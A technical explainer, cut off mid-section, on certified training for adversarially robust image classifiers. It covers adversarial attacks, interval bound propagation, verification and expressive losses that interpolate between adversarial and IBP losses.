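# Expressive losses in certified training: interpolating between an adversarial loss and an interval-bound loss

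## Background: two ways to approximate the worst-case loss

Certified training methods train neural networks so that a computer can afterwards prove that small changes to an input don't change the prediction. Networks that are easy to prove robust tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. An expressive loss is a training objective with one adjustable coefficient that controls this trade-off. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and argued that the adjustable range matters more than the particular formula. One end of the range is training against attacks, and the other is training against a guaranteed bound. Both approaches are older than expressive losses, and both approximate the worst-case loss, which nobody can compute exactly on networks of practical size.

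### Adversarial examples and the worst-case loss

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns one score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make the prediction wrong.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to tiny changes in many inputs adding up to a large change in the output. If a linear model has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε*mn*. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with an average weight size of 0.1, a change of 2/255 per input shifts the output by about 2.4. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same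 thing to happen.

To say what robustness means, fix an input $x$ with correct class $y$ and a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to any single coordinate. The allowed inputs form a box around $x$:

$$B(x,\varepsilon) = \{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every coordinate } j\}.$$

For each wrong class $i$, the logit difference, or margin, is $z_i(x') = f(x')_y - f(x')_i$, the score of the correct class minus the score of class $i$. The network is robust at $x$ if every margin stays positive over the whole box.

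Training needs a number to minimise, and the natural one is the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any point of the box produces. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big].$$

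The inner maximisation finds the input with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to make that loss low. The inner problem is hard to solve. Most networks in this field use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, and each ReLU may be on for some inputs in a box and off for others. The number of on-off patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and finding the exact maximum is NP-hard. Every practical method therefore replaces the exact maximum with something easier to compute.

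### Attacks give a lower bound

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every coordinate by the full radius:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)).$$

For logistic regression, this is exactly the worst point in the box. For a deep network, it is a guess based on the slope at one point, though often a good one. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The same kind of network misclassified 17.9% after training on such images.

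Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies the same idea in smaller steps. It starts at a random point in the box, then repeatedly steps in the direction of the gradient's signs and clips the result to the box. Adversarial training then updates the weights to reduce the loss at the final point, called the adversarial loss.

Since the attacked point lies inside the box, its loss can never exceed the worst-case loss. The adversarial loss is therefore a lower bound, but the size of the gap is an open question. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that PGD finds losses about as high as any gradient-based attack can. They noted that it does not rule out isolated points with much higher loss, and such points do exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training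 Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight on which PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts failed to change the prediction, but an exhaustive search of the same box found a version that the network classifies as a two.

### Interval bounds give an upper bound

Interval bound propagation (IBP) approximates the worst-case loss from above. It passes the whole box of allowed inputs through the network, rather than a single input, and computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron.

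At the input the limits are $x_j - \varepsilon$ and $x_j + \varepsilon$. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, it is convenient to write each interval as a midpoint μ and a half-width $r$. The layer's output then has

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values, and the new limits are $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output limits are simply $\max(0, \cdot)$ of its input limits. Repeating these two rules layer by layer produces limits on the output. Gowal and colleagues also fold the subtraction of scores into the last linear layer, so that the procedure bounds the margins directly and a little more tightly. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

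What comes out is a lower limit $\underline{z}_i$ for each margin, valid everywhere in the box. Turning these limits into a bound on the loss takes two properties of the loss function. The usual choice, cross-entropy, has both, as its formula makes plain:

$$L = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-z_i}\Big).$$

One property is translation invariance: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the loss depends on the margins alone. The other is monotonicity: lowering any margin raises the loss. Now put $\underline{z}_i$ in place of each margin. No point in the box has a smaller margin for any class, so no point has a higher loss, and that includes the worst one. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, proved the general version for the bounds they used. The loss computed on the IBP limits is the IBP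 loss, and

$$\text{adversarial loss} \;\le\; \text{worst-case loss} \;\le\; \text{IBP loss}.$$

The right-hand inequality would usually have slack even if each $\underline{z}_i$ were exact. One perturbation may minimise the margin against "cat" and a different one the margin against "dog", but the IBP loss is computed as if a single perturbation achieved both minima.

### A network with two inputs

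A small example shows both gaps. Take two classes, the input $x = (0, 0)$ and ε = 1, so that each coordinate ranges over [−1, 1]. The network has two hidden neurons and one margin:

$$a_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 1, \qquad a_2 = 2x_1 - 2x_2 - 1,$$
$$z = \text{ReLU}(a_1) - \text{ReLU}(a_2) + 2.25.$$

At the unperturbed input $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = -1$, so the margin is 3.25.

For the interval bound, the hidden neurons have midpoints 1 and −1 and half-widths 2 and 4, so $a_1$ lies in [−1, 3] and $a_2$ in [−5, 3]. After the ReLU, both intervals become [0, 3]. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0 − 3 + 2.25 = −0.75, which is negative, so IBP cannot prove robustness.

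The network is still robust. Its true lowest margin is 0.25, at the corner (1, −1). The interval calculation combined $a_1 = 0$ with $a_2 = 3$, but $a_2$ reaches 3 only at that corner, where $a_1 = 1$. IBP computes a separate range for each neuron and does not account for the inputs they share. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example, in which a network subtracts one of two identical neurons from the other. The output is always 0, but IBP computes a wide interval for it.

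FGSM instead underestimates the worst-case loss. At the starting point, $a_2$ is negative, so its ReLU is off and only $a_1$ affects the gradient. The attack therefore lowers both coordinates and reaches (−1, −1), where the margin is 2.25, missing the worst-case corner. A PGD run that happened to start at (0.5, −0.5) would find that corner, because the second ReLU is on at that starting point. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.10 for FGSM, 0.58 in the worst case and 1.14 for IBP.

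### Proving robustness after training

Training computes the bound millions of times, so the bound must be fast to compute. A verifier for a finished network can be much slower, and it may be complete or incomplete. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) calls a verifier sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. IBP is sound but incomplete, because a negative lower limit, as in the example above, leaves the question undecided.

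CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), is also incomplete but usually much tighter. It encloses each activation between two straight lines instead of two constants. For an unstable ReLU, whose input ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the upper line joins the points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, and the lower line has slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller gap. Because the lines are functions of the neuron's input, substituting them backwards through the layers preserves part of the dependence on the original $x$. On the two-input network, this raises the lower limit from −0.75 to −0.25, which is still too low for a proof.

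Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, developed a family of such algorithms, including a version that splits on ReLUs. In the example, split on the sign of $a_2$:

- If $a_2 \le 0$, its ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is at least 2.25.
- If $a_2 \ge 0$, its ReLU outputs $a_2$ itself. Since ReLU($a_1$) is never below $a_1$, the margin is at least $a_1 - a_2 + 2.25 = -x_1 + 3x_2 + 4.25$, which is at least 0.25 over the box.

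Both cases have positive lower limits, so a single split was enough to show that the network is robust. In general, the algorithm bounds each case, sets aside those with a positive lower limit, and splits the rest again, stopping early if it finds an input that the network misclassifies. Given unlimited time, it always determines whether a ReLU network is robust, but every split can double the number of cases, so researchers impose a time limit. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) still describes leading verifiers as linear relaxation plus branch and bound, with scalability depending on which neuron the algorithm splits next.

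The number of inputs that can be certified depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. Ferrari and colleagues increased certified accuracy by up to 28% on some networks by improving only the verifier, using constraints that link several neurons.

### Why training uses the loosest bound

A tighter bound can be worse to train against. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with several bounds, using each bound for both training and certification. IBP, the loosest, certified 86.8% of the test images, while CROWN, the tightest by their measure, certified 70.2%. hBox, which is provably tighter than IBP on every network, certified 83.7%.

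The hBox result is the most informative because Jovanović and colleagues also proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse. The problem must therefore be in the optimisation, and they point to two properties of the loss as a function of the weights.

The IBP and CROWN bounds differ in continuity and sensitivity. A single neuron with output ReLU($x + w$) + 1, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $w$ is a trainable weight, shows the difference in continuity. For any $w$ between −1 and 1, the true minimum output is 1, and IBP returns exactly 1. CROWN switches its lower line from slope 0 to slope 1 as $w$ passes zero, so its lower bound drops abruptly from 1 to 0. A gradient computed on one side of the jump gives no information about the other side. Sensitivity is how complicated the bound is as a function of shifts in the first layer's weights. This function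 is piecewise linear for IBP, but for CROWN it can be a ratio of polynomials whose degree grows exponentially with depth, and such functions can have many poor local optima.

This explains a tendency that has exceptions. On one fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a hybrid of CROWN and IBP beat plain IBP by 41.1% to 40.4%. Still, later work supports the explanation. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow dips. With ordinary gradients, training on DeepPoly (mathematically the same bound as CROWN) gave 90.04% certified accuracy, against 91.23% for IBP. With smoothing, DeepPoly rose to 91.88%. Tight bounds can therefore outperform IBP once the optimisation problem is easier, but this takes more computation, and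 IBP has remained the usual choice for the upper end of an expressive loss.

### Benchmarks, and why neither end suffices

Papers in this field report results on a few standard settings. CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, and is tested at radii of 2/255 and 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the smaller radius lets each colour value change by up to two levels. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels has 1,000; both use a radius of 1/255. The shrunken ImageNet is very hard. Gowal and colleagues trained the first provably robust model on it and certified 6.13% of the test images, compared with the 0.1% that always guessing the same class would yield.

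The usual network is CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced its current form, which has batch normalisation, a rescaling of each layer's values, after every layer but the last. The normalisation is meant to counter instability at the start of training on IBP bounds. Under a common scheme for choosing the initial weights, a layer with 32,768 inputs widens the intervals about 45-fold. Such training therefore begins with a radius of zero and raises it gradually. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, full batch normalisation by itself cut the share of test images without a certificate from 69.43% to 67.01%.

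Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a trained network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the classification correct over the whole box. Accuracy under attack is the share on which the attacks fail. The true robustness is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that re-tuned the main methods under common conditions, trained CNN7 at both ends of the range:

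| Setting | Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78 | about 0 | 33.16 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 | 19.82 | 19.84 |

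The zeros come from only ten images. Mao and colleagues ran branch and bound on the first ten test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and certified none of them. The PGD-trained networks may still be robust on many images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, strong attacks failed on 72.41% of the images, and the networks may well be robust on many of those. But nobody can show which ones, so the networks offer no guarantee to users who need one.

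IBP training has the opposite problem. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 is within 0.11 points of its accuracy under attack, so almost all of the robustness it shows under attack is proved. Gowal and colleagues had already noticed that a network trained this way adapts until the loose interval bound becomes tight. But this adaptation lowers standard accuracy. The same architecture reaches 91.27% with ordinary training, and it loses almost 24 points with IBP but fewer than three with PGD. Shi and colleagues found that neurons which are off over the whole box have the tightest intervals. Minimising the IBP loss therefore tends to switch neurons off, which partly explains the lost accuracy, because those neurons no longer help distinguish between classes.

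## Earlier losses that combined bounds with another training signal

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) reported in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that training on the IBP loss alone frequently diverged, because the intervals start out very loose. From 2018 onwards, researchers combined the bound with a second training signal, at first the loss on unperturbed inputs and later the loss on attacked ones. Nearly all of these losses contain a weight, and they differ from expressive losses mainly in how researchers used that weight.

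Here $z(x')$ is the vector of margins at an input $x'$, $\underline{z}$ is the vector of their IBP lower bounds over the box, and $\ell$ is cross-entropy as a function of the margins. The ordinary loss is $\ell(z(x))$, the adversarial loss is $\ell(z(x_{\text{adv}}))$, and the IBP loss is $\ell(\underline{z})$.

### Adding the ordinary loss

DiffAI, the system of Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, used the simplest combination, a sum with a fixed weight:

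$$\ell(z(x)) + 0.1 \cdot L_{\text{bound}}.$$

DiffAI can compute the bound term with several kinds of region, which differ in speed and precision. An interval box takes the least computation. A zonotope takes more, but it describes all neurons as linear functions of shared variables, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons that a box discards. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (Fan and Li, 2020) reports that DiffAI's best robustness results came from zonotopes, and that adding the ordinary loss at a fixed weight improved those results.

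Gowal and colleagues used IBP for the bound and put the weight on a schedule. Their loss is

$$\kappa \, \ell(z(x)) + (1-\kappa) \, \ell(\underline{z}).$$

Training starts at κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and κ then falls slowly to 1/2, a final value that worked on all four of their datasets. The radius gradually increases at the same time, and their ablation showed that this increase was necessary.

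On the two-input network of the previous section, the ordinary loss is 0.04 and the IBP loss is 1.14, so the mixture at κ = 1/2 is 0.59. This is close to the true worst-case loss of 0.58, but only by coincidence. The match is also less helpful than it seems, because the mixture's gradient comes from the unperturbed input and a loose interval, not directly from the worst corner.

One of the best-known results of this work also used an attack. Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote, citing direct communication with Gowal and colleagues, that the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 needed an extra PGD loss to reach an IBP error of 68.44%. Without that loss, the error was 73.52%. Adding an adversarial loss to the IBP loss therefore already reduced the error by about five points in 2018, although the formula above has no adversarial term.

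### CROWN-IBP: a second schedule between two bounds

Zhang and colleagues kept κ and added a coefficient β that mixes two kinds of bound:

$$\kappa \, \ell(z(x)) + (1-\kappa) \, \ell\big((1-\beta)\,\underline{z} + \beta\,\underline{z}^{\text{C}}\big).$$

The new term $\underline{z}^{\text{C}}$ is the CROWN-IBP bound. A forward pass computes interval bounds for every hidden neuron, then a single backward pass uses CROWN's linear relaxations to bound the margins. Full CROWN repeats the backward pass for every hidden layer, which is too slow for training large networks.

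The coefficient β averages two sets of margins inside the loss function. Both sets are valid lower limits, so any average of them is too, and the second term stays an upper bound on the worst-case loss whatever β is. On the two-input network, IBP gives a lower limit of −0.75 and CROWN-IBP gives −0.25. Setting β to 1/2 gives −0.5, which is still below the true minimum of 0.25. The coefficient κ averages losses instead of margins. One of these is the ordinary loss, which lies below the worst-case loss, so the total is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

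In most settings β falls from 1 to 0 while the radius grows, so training begins with tight bounds and ends on pure IBP. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that training on linear relaxations kept the weights small, or even shrank them, as the radius increased, and they conjectured that such training over-regularises the network. They also found that IBP works especially well for certifying networks trained with it. For one such network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP failed to certify 10.68% of the test images, while CROWN, usually the tighter method, failed on 65.26%. The exception to the schedule was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where β stayed at 1 throughout because the relaxation works better at small radii.

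Zhang and colleagues also varied κ to trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy. They tried three final values, each with eleven starting values, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With no ordinary loss, their large network reached 45.98% standard and 33.06% certified accuracy. When κ fell from 1 to 1/2, it reached 54.53% and 30.45%, so it gained more than eight points of standard accuracy and lost under three points of certified accuracy. Varying κ is close to what an expressive loss does, but the other end of the range is ordinary training, which does nothing for robustness. Fan and Li objected in 2020 that the ordinary loss is a loose lower bound on the worst-case loss, and that minimising it does not steer training towards a robust network.

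### Removing both coefficients

Shi and colleagues asked why IBP training needed such long schedules, and they treated the causes directly. Besides the batch normalisation described earlier, they changed the initial weights. For a layer with $n$ inputs, the expected width of the intervals grows by a factor of

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|,$$

where the ½ appears because a ReLU halves the width on average. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$ makes the mean absolute weight $2/n$ and the growth factor exactly 1.

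They also added two penalties during the warm-up, the phase in which the radius grows:

$$\ell(\underline{z}) + w\,(L_{\text{tight}} + L_{\text{relu}}), \qquad w = w_0\,(1 - \varepsilon/\varepsilon_{\text{target}}).$$

The tightness penalty applies when the average interval in the hidden layers becomes much wider than the interval at the input. The ReLU penalty keeps always-on and always-off neurons roughly balanced by comparing how much each group contributes to the mean and variance of its layer. The weight $w$ reaches zero when the radius reaches its target, and from then on the loss is the IBP loss alone.

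The new initialisation and the penalties work better together than alone. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with batch normalisation already in place, the initialisation by itself raised the verified error slightly, from 67.01% to 67.63%. The penalties by themselves lowered it to 66.34%, and both together lowered it to 65.58%. These runs took 160 epochs, while earlier methods used 2,000 or more.

So stable IBP training does not need κ or β, although Shi and colleagues still increase the radius gradually and vary $w$ on a schedule. But κ had also been used to trade certified accuracy for standard accuracy. Their method improves the upper end of the range but provides no way to make that trade.

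### COLT: attacks inside a relaxation

Other researchers started from adversarial training and tried to make its networks easier to verify. Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, did this by attacking the hidden layers. Their method, COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), proceeds in stages:

1. At stage 0, run PGD on the input box and train the whole network.
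2. At stage $j$, freeze the first $j$ layers and compute a zonotope $C_j(x)$ that contains every value those layers can output for inputs in the box.
3. Search $C_j(x)$ for the point with the highest loss, and train the remaining layers on it.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write the loss at stage $j$ as

$$\kappa\Big[\max_{h \in C_j(x)} L(f^j(h), y) + \rho_j \sum_k [-l_k]_+ [u_k]_+\Big] + (1-\kappa)\max_{h \in C_{j-1}(x)} L(f^{j-1}(h), y) + \gamma\|\theta^j\|_1,$$

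where $f^j$ is the part of the network after the frozen layers, $\theta^j$ are its weights, and $[a]_+$ means $\max(a, 0)$. The numbers $l_k$ and $u_k$ are the lower and upper limits of neuron $k$ in the next layer. Their product term is positive only for unstable neurons, so minimising it pushes neurons to be always on or always off. The last term keeps the weights small. Here κ rises from 0 to 1 early in each stage and only smooths the change from the previous stage's loss.

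In the two-input network, suppose for simplicity that the region is the interval box, where each hidden neuron outputs anything from 0 to 3. An attack on the hidden layer can then find the same impossible pair of values that IBP combined, which gives the IBP margin of −0.75. A zonotope usually excludes some of these impossible points. The loss from such an attack may be above the worst-case loss, because the region is too large, or below it, because the attack may miss the maximum.

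COLT did well at small radii, but it is awkward to use because Balunovic and Vechev set a different $\rho_j$ and training radius for every stage. Later stages rely on the relaxation for more of the network, so the stages form a kind of path from attacks to bounds, with one step per stage, but no single parameter moves the final objective along it.

### AdvIBP: both losses, with weights chosen by the optimiser

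Fan and Li put the adversarial loss and the IBP loss into one sum:

$$\kappa_1\,\ell(z(x_{\text{adv}})) + \kappa_2\,\ell(\underline{z}).$$

Fan and Li reasoned that the adversarial loss bounds the worst-case loss from below and the interval-bound loss bounds it from above, so reducing both should also reduce the worst-case loss. If the weights $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ add up to 1, the weighted sum of the two is the loss later called MTL-IBP, one of the three expressive losses. However, Fan and Li thought a plain weighted sum was inadequate when the two objectives conflict, which they expected to be the normal case. They therefore built AdvIBP, an optimiser that sets the weights automatically.

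AdvIBP compares the gradients of the two losses, $g_{\text{adv}}$ and $g_{\text{IBP}}$. If their dot product is positive, one step can reduce both, and the update follows the direction halfway between them. If it is zero or negative, the optimiser gives one loss priority and removes from its gradient the part that would raise the other. When the adversarial loss has priority, for instance, the update uses

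$$g_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}}, g_{\text{IBP}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{IBP}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{IBP}},$$

which is perpendicular to $g_{\text{IBP}}$ and leaves the IBP loss unchanged to first order. In practice the optimiser computes the weights from running averages of earlier gradients, because weights that depend on the current batch would bias the update.

Fan and Li prioritise either the adversarial loss or the IBP loss based on the strength of the attack. They measure how much further the loss could rise inside the box if it were linear around the attacked point. If this value is below a threshold, the attack counts as strong and the adversarial loss takes priority. The threshold shrinks to zero during training, so the IBP loss takes priority in most conflicts towards the end. The priority therefore still follows a schedule, but it also depends on the gradients.

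As a baseline, Fan and Li trained with both weights fixed at 1. This sum is twice the average of the two losses, so its gradient differs only in scale. With AdvIBP, the share of test images that IBP could not certify was 9.1% to 31.9% lower than with this baseline. This is limited evidence against simple averaging because Fan and Li reported only one fixed ratio, and a different one might have done much better.

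One of Fan and Li's weaker results also suggests that the ratio mattered. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AdvIBP did worse than both CROWN-IBP and COLT, and they suspected that minimising the IBP loss had used up too much of the network's capacity. If so, the natural fix at small radii would be to put less weight on the IBP loss. AdvIBP offers no direct way to do this, and Fan and Li counted not having to tune a weight among its advantages.

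### IBP-R: a larger attack and a penalty on loose neurons

By 2022 branch-and-bound verifiers had improved enough to change what training needed to achieve. The IBP bound no longer had to prove robustness by itself. The network only had to be easy for a much stronger verifier. De Palma and colleagues, several of whom later worked on expressive losses, designed IBP-R for this purpose. After a warm-up, its loss is

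$$\max_{x' \in B(x,\,c\varepsilon)} \ell(z(x')) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_k [-l_k]_+ [u_k]_+ + \gamma\|\theta\|_1, \qquad c \ge 1.6.$$

The attack searches a box at least 1.6 times as wide as the one the verifier will check, so that the network becomes robust over a larger region than the proof requires. The middle term measures how loose the verifier's relaxation is. For an unstable ReLU whose input ranges from $l$ to $u$, the tightest convex region around the function is a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Its base is $-l$ and its height is $u$, so its area is $-lu/2$. In the two-input network, the two triangles have areas of 1.5 and 7.5, and branch and bound finished the proof by splitting on the neuron with the larger triangle. A neuron that is always on or always off adds nothing to the term.

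IBP supplies the limits $l_k$ and $u_k$ for all layers at once, which makes the method much simpler than COLT. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it trained in less than a third of COLT's time. De Palma and colleagues also switch the penalty off for any training image on which the attack succeeds, because the verifier will probably not prove robustness for that image and finding a counterexample does not require a tight relaxation. This method also uses a coefficient κ, which rises from 0 to 1 during the warm-up to replace the ordinary loss with the full objective.

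Raising the penalty weight ρ never turns the objective into a bound-based loss such as the IBP loss, because the triangle areas it penalizes don't measure whether the margins are positive. A very large ρ would produce neurons that never change state, without constraining the class scores.

### SABR: one coefficient that reaches both ends

Before SABR, then, researchers either fixed the mixing weight, moved it on a schedule or left it to the optimiser, or they used a loss that could not reach both the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. Fan and Li had written down a sum that reaches both and then tried it at one setting. Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, arrived at an adjustable loss from another direction, by shrinking the region that IBP has to cover. Their coefficient λ lies between 0 and 1, and SABR computes the loss in three steps:

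1. Attack the input in the usual way to find a point $x_{\text{adv}}$ in the full box.
2. Project that point onto the smaller box of radius (1 − λ)ε around $x$, by clipping each coordinate. Call the result $x'$.
3. Run IBP on the box of radius λε around $x'$, and compute the cross-entropy of the resulting margins.

The projection keeps the small box within the original one. At λ = 0, the small box is just the attacked point, so the loss is the adversarial loss. At λ = 1, the projection moves the centre back to $x$, and the loss is the IBP loss. The expressive-loss paper of 2023 proved that SABR meets its definition of an expressive loss.

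On the two-input network, suppose the attack has found the worst corner, (1, −1). For λ = 0.1, the centre moves to (0.9, −0.9) and the small box has radius 0.1. The first hidden neuron then lies in [0.8, 1.2] and the second in [2.2, 3], so the lower limit on the margin is 0.8 − 3 + 2.25 = 0.05. Full IBP gave −0.75, and the true minimum is 0.25. As λ grows, the limit falls as 0.25 − 2λ until it reaches −0.75 at λ = 0.5, and it stays there for larger λ.

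The rationale of Müller and colleagues was that a small, well-chosen part of the input region is enough to approximate the worst-case loss over all of it. Interval errors build up from layer to layer, and a smaller starting box produces far less error, so training regularises the network less. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) expresses the idea as a maximum over all permitted centres:

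$$L_{\text{SABR}} = \max_{x' \in B(x,\,\varepsilon-\tau)} L_{\text{IBP}}(x', \tau), \qquad \tau = \lambda\varepsilon.$$

If a computer could find this maximum exactly, SABR would never underestimate the worst-case loss. The worst input lies within τ of some permitted centre, and the IBP loss of the small box around that centre is at least the loss at the worst input.

Real attacks don't find the exact maximum, so SABR gives no guarantee during training. If the attack on the two-input network had been FGSM instead, it would have ended at (−1, −1). With λ = 0.1, both hidden neurons would then be off throughout the small box, and the lower limit would be 2.25, while the true minimum is 0.25. The limit falls below 0.25 only when λ exceeds 0.75, so the λ needed to cover the worst input depends on the attack. The guarantees for the finished network are unaffected, because a separate verifier checks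 the full box after training.

If this explanation is right, small boxes should help most on unperturbed inputs, where over-regularisation does the most damage. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) includes a preliminary test of SABR on networks that compress and reconstruct images. Boxes a tenth of the full radius improved both baseline and certified performance and, as predicted, improved the baseline much more. This supports the claim about regularisation, but it can't show that the boxes captured the worst inputs, because a loss that simply gave the bound less influence should produce the same pattern.

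Müller and colleagues chose λ separately for each benchmark and kept the training aids of Shi and colleagues, computing the ReLU penalty on the small boxes. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they also multiplied the interval widths by a constant below 1 after each ReLU. This shrinking further reduces the influence of the bound and adds a second coefficient. It also means that λ = 1, the upper end of the range, no longer gives the IBP loss.

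*TAPS* (2023) uses IBP for the early layers of the network and PGD for the later ones. IBP bounds the output of the early layers, and PGD searches within those bounds for the point that is worst for the later layers. A gradient connector passes the gradient from the attack back to the interval limits, so both parts train together. STAPS is the same method with SABR's small box as the input to the early layers, so users must choose both the size of the box and the layer where the attack takes over.

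## The definition of an expressive loss and what is proved about it

De Palma and colleagues suspected that SABR's results came from the range of its coefficient rather than from its small boxes, and they used that range to define a property that other losses can also have.

### Three conditions

Fix the network's weights, an input with its label, and the point $x_{\text{adv}}$ that the attack returned. This gives two numbers, the adversarial loss and the IBP loss:

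$$A = \ell(z(x_{\text{adv}})), \qquad U = \ell(\underline{z}), \qquad A \le U.$$

A family of losses $L_\alpha$, with one member for each α between 0 and 1, is expressive if the following holds for all weights and inputs:

1. $A \le L_\alpha \le U$ for every α.
2. $L_\alpha$ is continuous in α and increases with it.
3. $L_0 = A$ and $L_1 = U$.

The first condition follows from the other two, because a quantity that starts at $A$, ends at $U$ and never falls must stay between them. "Increases" has to allow $L_\alpha$ to stay constant, because it cannot rise if the attack and the interval bound give the same loss. De Palma and colleagues call α the over-approximation coefficient. They state the definition for any incomplete verifier but use IBP.

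Because $L_\alpha$ is continuous in α and the true worst-case loss lies between $A$ and $U$, at least one α makes $L_\alpha$ equal to the worst-case loss. That α differs from image to image and changes as the weights change, but training uses the same α for every image. $L_\alpha$ can therefore be above the worst-case loss for some images and below it for others. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls this kind of interpolation "unsound but favourable". It is unsound because a low training loss does not guarantee a low worst-case loss.

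The definition requires only that the loss can take every value between the two bounds, so $L_\alpha$ need not be close to the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues looked for the α that brought $L_\alpha$ closest to the worst-case loss on average, using a branch-and-bound estimate in place of the exact value. They found that this α did not necessarily give the best network.

### Three losses built from averages

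De Palma and colleagues constructed three expressive losses and deliberately kept them as simple as possible. Each takes a weighted average of a quantity from the attack, with weight 1 − α, and a quantity from the interval bound, with weight α.

CC-IBP, where CC stands for convex combination, averages the margins and then applies cross-entropy:

$$L_\alpha^{\text{CC}} = \ell\big((1-\alpha)\,z(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline{z}\big).$$

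The average in CC-IBP resembles the β-average in CROWN-IBP, with the attacked margins in place of one of the two lower bounds. Setting α to 0 gives $A$, and setting it to 1 gives $U$. The averaged margin for class $i$ is $z_i(x_{\text{adv}}) - \alpha d_i$, where $d_i = z_i(x_{\text{adv}}) - \underline{z}_i$ is the gap between the attacked margin and its lower bound. No $d_i$ is negative, because the attacked point lies inside the box. Raising α therefore lowers each margin or leaves it unchanged, and since cross-entropy rises when a margin falls, the loss never decreases as α rises. The loss is also continuous in α because cross-entropy is continuous. These properties make CC-IBP expressive.

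MTL-IBP averages the two losses themselves. The name refers to multi-task learning, with robustness to attacks and ease of verification as the two tasks:

$$L_\alpha^{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)A + \alpha U = A + \alpha(U - A).$$

As a function of α, this is a straight line from $A$ to $U$. The proof relies only on the fact that its slope, $U - A$, is never negative.

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses. Undoing the logarithm gives a weighted geometric mean:

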